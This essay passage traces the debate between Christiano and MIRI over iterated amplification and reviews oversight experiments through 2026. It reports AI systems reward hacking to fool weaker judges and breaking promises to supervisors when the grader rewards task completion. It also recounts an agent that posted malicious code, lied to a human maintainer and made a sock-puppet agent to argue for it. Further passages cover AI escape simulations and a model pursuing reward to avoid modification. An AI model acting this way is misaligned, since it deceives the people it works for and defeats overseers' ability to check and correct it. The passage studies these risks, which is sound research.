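MIRI's researchers also had specific objections to Christiano's plan. *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal* (Yudkowsky, 2018) presents Yudkowsky's objections, interspersed with Christiano's replies. Most of the objections concern amplification, the step in which copies of an agent work together. Yudkowsky could not see any concrete version of the plan in which all the parts worked at the same time.

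Yudkowsky argued that good intentions do not automatically pass from the parts of a system to the whole. In a thought experiment by the philosopher John Searle, a person who knows no Chinese follows written rules for handling Chinese characters, and the room as a whole can converse in Chinese. The person inside cannot use that ability to order a meal they would like. Yudkowsky also imagined an amplified system of workers who each live for one day, start out knowing arithmetic, and are bright enough to learn algebra by the evening. He asked how they could invent Hessian-free optimisation, a method of training neural networks.

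The method depends on the Hessian H, a table that records how the slope of the loss in each direction changes as each weight changes. For a network with a million weights, the table has a trillion entries, so the method never writes it out. It needs only the product of H and a direction v, which it can estimate from two ordinary gradients: Hv ≈ (∇L(w + εv) − ∇L(w)) / ε, where ε is a small number. Yudkowsky chose the example because he knew of no everyday metaphor that would explain the method to someone without calculus. If the workers produced it anyway, he thought, they would in effect be running a larger program that they did not understand, and they could not tell whether that program used the result for good or evil.

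Christiano agreed that a system of aligned parts can be unaligned. He thought systems go wrong only when something in them optimises for the wrong thing, so he wanted to start with weak agents that don't do this, combine them in a way that adds ability without adding such optimisation, and repeat. Whether that is possible depends on how far people can split up difficult thinking, which he proposed to test by experiment. In the comments he predicted good demonstrations within about one or two years. Two years later he was happy with the progress overall, but admitted it had been much slower than he had hoped.

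How long each worker has to think matters a great deal. One commenter found it plausible that large teams of scientists could make any kind of intellectual progress if each had a week to think, but doubted that ten million scientists with ten minutes each could replace one scientist with a week. Their sessions would add up to almost 10,000 weeks, but nobody would have time to absorb what the others had found. Christiano thought the group could divide up the knowledge as well as the work, with different people keeping track of different parts of a theory. He claimed this was always possible for knowledge that people can write down formally, such as calculus.

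Christiano also offered AlphaGo as a model. Its search improves on the network's choice of moves, and the network then learns from the improved choices. Yudkowsky replied that Go provides an outside standard, because every game ends in a win or a loss. A group of workers has no such standard, so its own judgement limits how far it can improve. Christiano accepted this limit but expected human judgement to reach good enough answers eventually.

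### Doing only what people asked for

Suppose engineers train an AI to write programs that solve a Rubik's Cube. They can run each program and count the moves, but they can't easily tell whether it also manipulates the computer's memory to send mobile phone signals. Yudkowsky called this the "X-and-only-X" problem. Engineers can check during training that a program does X, but safety requires that it do X without harmful extras. Yudkowsky thought it extremely plausible that difficulties of this general kind would make a careful team take two years longer than a careless team that ignored them.

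Christiano's plan had two parts. The overseer would again need some insight into the agent's reasoning, perhaps from a second system that shares the agent's weights and explains what the agent is doing. Researchers would also look for situations where the agent was especially likely to behave badly, or for proof that it wouldn't. He considered both parts hard but saw no reason yet to be very pessimistic. If someone convinced him that either was impossible, he would largely accept that his approach was doomed.

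A perfect copy of a trustworthy person would avoid the problem, since its work would have the same properties as that person's. This idea interested Yudkowsky more than any other in Christiano's programme, but he thought exact imitation was generally harder than superior performance. A program that beats the Go master Shusaku is easier to build than one whose play a scholar can't distinguish from his. A person is far cleverer than a pocket calculator but can't imitate one without pencil and paper. An AI that could imitate people exactly would therefore be a superintelligence, and it would be dangerous before anyone had used it to align anything.

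A less powerful AI might manage a rough copy, but whether that copy is safe depends on how it differs from the original. Yudkowsky would trust a copy of Christiano known to be slightly less intelligent and otherwise the same, but he would not trust one merely because people couldn't tell it from the real Christiano, since it might do harmful things that people cannot detect. Christiano agreed that perfect imitation was implausible and said he did not rely on it. His imitations would make many mistakes, but he hoped to ensure that they never optimised for the wrong thing. His answer therefore depends on the same two-part plan, which he had already called hard.

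### How much slower is too slow

Yudkowsky recalled a scheme of Christiano's for getting faithful imitations from untrusted AIs. People would train a million predictors, varied enough that at least one would have honest prediction as its only goal. Whenever the predictors disagreed, people would check what a real person did and drop the predictors that were wrong. Yudkowsky objected that this would make the system a million times slower and might require millions of samples, each a day of someone's thinking. He could accept a slowdown of about 20-fold, but he did not believe a careful project could be a million times ahead of its rivals.

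Christiano set a stricter limit, considering even a 10-fold slowdown almost hopeless. The million predictors had been one of three possible techniques, and he had since become pessimistic about it, though he thought it would need far fewer samples than Yudkowsky had estimated. The limits of 10 and 20 probably differ because MIRI's leaders put more hope than Christiano did in a careful project with a substantial lead.

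### Whether theory avoids the same problems

Christiano called all these difficulties legitimate and largely agreed with Yudkowsky's description of them. Yudkowsky acknowledged that he couldn't point to any MIRI paper that would align an AGI either. He thought the idea of trustworthy imitation might be vital one day, and he recommended giving Christiano as much money as he could use.

They still disagreed about what to do next. Christiano thought most of these problems would come up in MIRI's programme too, only later, and that work on decision theory or logical uncertainty amounted to "procrastinating on the key difficulties". For example, he had argued in the comments on Dewey's post in 2017 that a logical inductor can be unreliable in much the same way as a neural network. He had also argued that MIRI has to break thinking down into small steps too, and that its steps must be simple enough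 for a computer to carry out, while his only had to be simple enough for a person. Dai suspected that Christiano's approach looked better partly because fewer people had criticised it. Christiano replied that it was also much more concrete, which made it easier to criticise.

He could see agent foundations solving these problems, rather than postponing them, mainly if people gave up large-scale machine learning, which he considered a very serious handicap. He did not think it obvious whether beating Google to AGI without large-scale machine learning was more promising than proving P ≠ NP, one of the most famous open problems in computer science. One commenter replied that Soares did not expect to give up large-scale machine learning, and that he expected aligned AGI, if it came at all, to combine ordinary machine learning with methods that looked quite different.

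Yudkowsky based his distrust of machine learning on a comparison with evolution. Natural selection shaped people entirely by how well they passed on their genes, yet passing on genes is not among people's hundreds of goals. He expected any training method like the existing ones to produce the same kind of mismatch in a generally intelligent AI. Christiano replied that nobody was trying to prevent this mismatch during evolution. Trainers can set up situations in which the goal they want leads to different behaviour from other possible goals, and they can use one AI to help train another that is only slightly more capable. He also thought trainers had an easier target, closer to breeding an animal to be docile than to breeding it to care about something complicated. He saw a reasonable chance that people could breed docile creatures of superhuman intelligence with the basic methods they already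 had.

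## What experiments and events since 2018 show

### The AI that people built

The leading AI systems of 2026 are messy AI. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google use gradient descent to train large neural networks to predict text, then use reinforcement learning to make them better at tasks such as programming and mathematics. Nobody gave these systems an explicit theory of reasoning. *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in November 2026 Christiano pointed to hundreds of mathematical results that systems from OpenAI and Anthropic had produced in about a month. The success of these systems strongly supports his earlier advice to prepare for prosaic AGI. When he gave that advice, he would say only that the chance of prosaic AGI was above 10%.

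The progress of learned AI systems is much weaker evidence about whether people can align them, because powerful systems that nobody understands are what MIRI feared. Their progress does make MIRI's alternative of building AI on new principles harder to carry out, since anyone who tries it now has to catch up with learned systems that do original mathematics.

Christiano argued that an AI needs only the vaguest understanding of people to guess that they would object to being killed, and language models understand people far better than that. After OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023, one researcher with ties to MIRI wrote that the progress of language models favoured Christiano in some of his debates with Yudkowsky. The researcher would have expected it to be harder to build a system that both interprets requests correctly and cares about them as much as GPT-4 appeared to. Yudkowsky answers that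 he always expected a capable AI to understand what people mean, and that getting it to care is a separate problem. The researcher thought understanding and caring were hard to tell apart in GPT-4 but would diverge as systems got cleverer. On this reading, Christiano was right about the systems of 2023, but the dispute about superhuman ones is still open.

### The 2018 amplification experiment

*Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) tested iterated amplification on five small puzzles with exact answers. In one, the agent received a rule that sends each number from 1 to 64 to another number, and had to find where a given number ends up after up to 64 applications. In another, it had to find the distance between two points in a network of 64 points and 128 one-way links.

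The first puzzle is easy to split into smaller questions. To find where the number 5 lands after 64 steps, someone can ask where it lands after 32 steps, and then where that number lands after another 32. Six halvings reduce the problem to single steps, which anyone can look up in the rule.

The agent began by answering at random. An overseer split each question into parts, had copies of the agent answer them, and combined the answers (amplification). The agent then learned to predict the combined answer directly (distillation). Once the agent could answer the simplest questions, the overseer could use it to answer slightly harder ones, and the agent learned those too. A second network learned to imitate the overseer, so the researchers did not have to consult the overseer about every question.

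The agents learned almost as quickly as networks trained directly on the correct answers, though they needed about twice as much computation per question. They needed only tens of thousands of outside examples, from which the second network learned the overseer's part, while ordinary training took tens of millions of correct answers.

Yudkowsky had objected to the comparison with AlphaGo because AlphaGo had wins and losses as an outside standard. This experiment partly answers him, since the agent improved although nobody told it whether its answers were right. But the overseer was a program the researchers had written, and its way of splitting the puzzles was sound. Christiano and colleagues pointed out that the experiment doesn't show whether people can split up interesting real tasks, and Yudkowsky's doubts were about tasks like inventing a new method of training neural networks.

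The puzzles also gave the agent no opportunity to pursue an aim of its own, so the experiment tested ability and not alignment. The finished agent does not work by splitting questions. Christiano and colleagues expected it to find its own shortcuts, which make it efficient. But the agent is then another messy AI, and the overseer's orderly reasoning can no longer be seen in its weights. The result modestly supports amplification as a way to train capable systems.

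### Weaker overseers and stronger systems

Researchers have since done more work on the related question of how well a weaker overseer can supervise a stronger system. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) had language models play four games. In the first, a judge listens to two models argue and picks a side. In the second, the party game Mafia, villagers try to identify a hidden killer. The third is a search for a deliberate flaw in a computer program, and the fourth simulates an AI's attempt to escape from the company that made it.

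Engels and colleagues rated the models with the Elo system from chess, in which the chance that an overseer with rating G beats an adversary with rating H is 1 / (1 + 10^((H − G)/400)). An overseer 400 points behind therefore wins about one game in 11. They gave each model one rating as an overseer and another as an adversary, and worked out how both depend on the model's general ability. They then calculated the odds that every step succeeds in a chain like ALBA's, in which each system, once people trust it, oversees a slightly stronger one.

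When the final system is 400 points above the first overseer in general ability, the chain succeeds 9.4% of the time in the escape simulation, 10.0% in the search for flaws, 13.5% in Mafia and 51.7% in debate. The debate figure is less encouraging than it looks, because a judge who guesses at random is right half the time. The chain succeeds less often as the final system gets stronger.

The same formula shows when small steps help. Suppose ratings in a game rise point for point with general ability, and an overseer has a 400-point advantage over an adversary of equal ability. A single step of 400 points then has a 50% chance of success. Two steps of 200 points each have a 76% chance, and both succeed 58% of the time. Without the advantage, the single step succeeds 9% of the time, while the two smaller steps each succeed 24% of the time and both succeed 6% of the time. Christiano's plan to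 train each system with one that is only slightly different in ability therefore improves the odds only where catching bad behaviour is easier than getting away with it. He had himself noted that some bad actions are easier to carry out than to detect.

These percentages are rough. The models played adversaries because their prompts told them to, and Engels and colleagues calculated the results of the chains from single games instead of running the chains. Christiano's overseer would also have more help than most of these overseers, since amplification is supposed to make it more capable than the agent it trains.

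Several experiments from 2026 test whether AI can provide that help through debate, in which AI systems argue against each other in front of a weaker judge. Christiano helped propose this method in 2018. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), a stronger model solved programming and logic problems and a weaker one judged the solutions. In three of five pairs of models, adding a critic raised the judge's score by 7 to 16 points, on a measure that gives equal weight to right and wrong solutions. The judge improved mainly by approving fewer wrong solutions. In the other two pairs, the critic made no difference. The critic helped only when it was better than the judge at recognising wrong solutions and the judge checked its claims rather than just summarising them. Elasky and colleagues acknowledge that five pairs are too few to establish this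 as a general rule.

People may make better judges than weak AI models do. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) questioned people about unfamiliar topics in science and technology, after setting up the experiment so that about half of them started with a false belief. Reading a debate between two copies of a strong model raised the share who chose the right answer from 41.3% to 57.6%, which still left more than four in ten wrong. The share did not rise when a single AI argued for one answer. Among AI judges, debate raised the accuracy of GPT-5.2 from 85% to 90%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85% to 79%, a drop that may be due to chance. This matters for Christiano's programme because a human is the overseer only at the start, and AI does increasingly more of the judging in later rounds.

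Judging is harder when the verdicts serve as rewards, because training reinforces wrong answers that the judge accepts. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) studied this problem in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. They used reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), in which an AI judge supplies the reward, to train a Google Gemini model to solve mathematics problems, with a weaker Gemini model as judge. When the judge saw only the solutions, the rewards kept rising while the share of correct answers started to fall, because the model was learning to write wrong solutions that the judge would accept.

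Kenton and colleagues then had the same model also play a critic, which earned more reward when the judge accepted fewer solutions. The judge stayed reliable for much longer. The best accuracy was 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without the critic and 77.3% for a model trained on the true answers, so the critic closed about 45% of the gap. But in early trials the critic won almost every time by writing at great length, and the researchers had to limit it to 150 words. They think debaters will probably learn to exploit the judge unless restricted.

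These experiments support Christiano's view that a weak overseer can get real help from a stronger AI that people do not fully trust. They do not establish his oversight lemma, which says that an aligned and more capable overseer will produce an aligned agent. The debate experiments also used questions with known answers so that researchers could tell when the judge was wrong, but those are the questions on which people least need an AI judge. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports no documented case, as of October 2026, of a leading company using such methods in production.

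### Aims that nobody chose

In Kenton's experiment, the model learned behaviour that fooled the judge. It is harder to tell whether a system also comes to aim at whatever its grader, the automated process that scores its work, will reward. As long as the grader rewards what the developers want, a system with that aim behaves just like one that tries to do what they intend.

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, found a way to separate the two. They took versions of OpenAI's model o3 that the company had saved at different stages of reinforcement learning, before any safety training, and made two copies of each. They trained one copy on thousands of invented articles, memos and transcripts in which the grader rewards finishing a task by any means while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, and the other on documents with the two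 preferences swapped. They then gave both copies a programming task in which they had to choose between finishing the job and keeping an explicit promise to a supervisor.

The late version broke its promise 87% of the time when the documents said the grader rewarded finishing the task, and 9% of the time when they said it rewarded honesty. The figures for an early version were 40% and 24%, so the gap grew from 16 percentage points to 78. The researchers saw a similar trend, averaged over 14 tests, on harmless questions of programming style, such as whether to use single or double quotation marks. When they left the grader out, the model's sensitivity to the wishes of users, OpenAI's leadership and the law changed comparatively little.

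The documents were necessary because a model may recognise a stated preference as a test and give the answer the testers seem to want. Christiano raised the same problem in a November 2026 lecture, saying that AI systems already adjust their behaviour to what they think an evaluator is looking for (quoted in Gibbs, 2026, *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments*).

The evidence comes mainly from programming tasks and one company's training run, and the effect may not be general. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried the method on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and found no such effect.

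*Physics of RL* gives a theoretical reason to expect reward-seeking to become more common. It hypothesises that more varied training makes systems more likely to seek reward. Suppose training consists of 10,000 rounds. If every round uses the same kind of task, a trick that works only on that task can earn reward 10,000 times. If the rounds cover 1,000 kinds of task, each specialised trick can earn reward only about ten times, but working out what the grader rewards can earn it every time. In the paper's simplified mathematical model, enough variety makes reward-seeking dominant after training even if it is very rare at the start. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), with contributors from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces a mathematical framework for measuring the training pressures that make a trait more common, which should help researchers test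 arguments like this one.

Both sides had warned of trouble like this. Christiano wrote in 2016 that engineers could use reinforcement learning only to maximise something easy to calculate, and MIRI's researchers described a system that exploits a glitch for points. But Yudkowsky's comparison with evolution suggests a different failure, in which a trained AI ends up with aims other than its reward. An AI that pursues reward for its own sake would be an exception to that analogy and closer to Christiano's early worry. An AI could also pursue reward only to keep its makers from changing it while it waits to act on some other goal, which would be the treacherous turn. Højmark and colleagues say their definition does not distinguish between these two cases.

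The results give less support to Christiano's proposed remedy. In 2018 he suggested that trainers could set up situations in which the intended goal and other possible goals lead to different behaviour. But as Højmark and colleagues point out, a system that correctly anticipates its grader will do well in those situations too, so training has nothing to penalise. They did, however, detect and measure the problem in an existing system without a theory of good reasoning, which is the kind of progress Christiano had hoped for when he turned from conceptual work to experiments in 2017.

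### Where Christiano and MIRI stand

In 2016 Christiano thought humanity would probably cope with prosaic AGI. He is now much more alarmed. In his Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November 2026, he described an AI takeover as AI systems pursuing their own goals when people can no longer stop them. Wells (2026) reports in *Driverless* that he put the chance of this happening within three years at "something like a coin flip" if development continues as fast as possible. He hoped the real figure was lower, because governments might slow development.

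*'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026) recounts one of his examples, which came from a safety evaluation by the UK AI Security Institute. An agent running on Anthropic's model Claude posted malicious code on a public site to complete a challenge. When a human maintainer got in its way, the agent lied about what it had done and created a second agent, which posed as a user of the software and argued that the request was reasonable.

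In a podcast interview the following week (Patel 2026, *Paul Christiano*), Christiano gave his estimates for the next year. He put the risk of a takeover closer to 10% than to 1%, and significantly higher if developers rush ahead without precautions. He saw perhaps a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within the year unless development slows. He had recently joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation but was speaking as a private citizen.

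According to Patel's summary, Christiano thinks better graders and fixes for reward hacking should help for the next few generations of models, but no single current approach has better than even odds of letting people control a superintelligence. The hope is that AI systems will work out a solution while they are rapidly improving. This resembles Christiano's original programme, in which each generation of AI helps to align the next, except that the AI now also has to find the method. His 2017 estimate of up to 50% for iterated amplification was for a different and easier goal, so comparing the two figures does not show how much his confidence has fallen. The clearer change is that he now thinks little time is left.

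He wants companies to stop improving their training algorithms until they can protect their models and research from theft. Otherwise, he argued, they might slow down for safety and a rival could steal their work and race ahead. According to Constantin, he estimated that better security would take at least some months, possibly six to 12. In the lectures, he also called for developers to stop training bigger and smarter models until they have the means to slow down later.

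Yudkowsky and Soares also want a halt, for a more basic reason. Their 2025 book for general readers, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that a superintelligence built with anything like present methods would kill everyone, a danger that better protection against theft would not remove.

The two sides still disagree about the comparison with evolution. In a 2022 list of his agreements and disagreements with Yudkowsky, Christiano called it a relatively weak analogy and again preferred the comparison with animal breeding. He thought people bred for friendliness would quite likely be friendly across the present range of human behaviour. If the smartest of the friendly people kept running the breeding process carefully, he thought it might not break down until far beyond present human abilities.

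One critic complained that the book has a whole chapter on evolution but no answer to this. A MIRI staff member gave a personal answer, which Yudkowsky and Soares had not reviewed. Tigers are bright orange because their prey cannot easily tell orange from green. They evolved to be hard for deer to see, but they are still conspicuous to anyone with better colour vision. Trainers, too, can select only for what they know how to check, so a learned system may differ from what they want in ways they cannot see.

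The critic replied that neural networks tend to learn simple patterns, so training does not pick at random among all the systems that pass its tests. The result then depends on whether the simplest pattern that fits the training data is one that people want. The staff member agreed that this tendency is real and gives some hope, but thought it too weak to solve the problem. Højmark's experiment gives a reason to worry even if the tendency is strong, because "do whatever the grader rewards" is also a simple rule and fits the training data perfectly.
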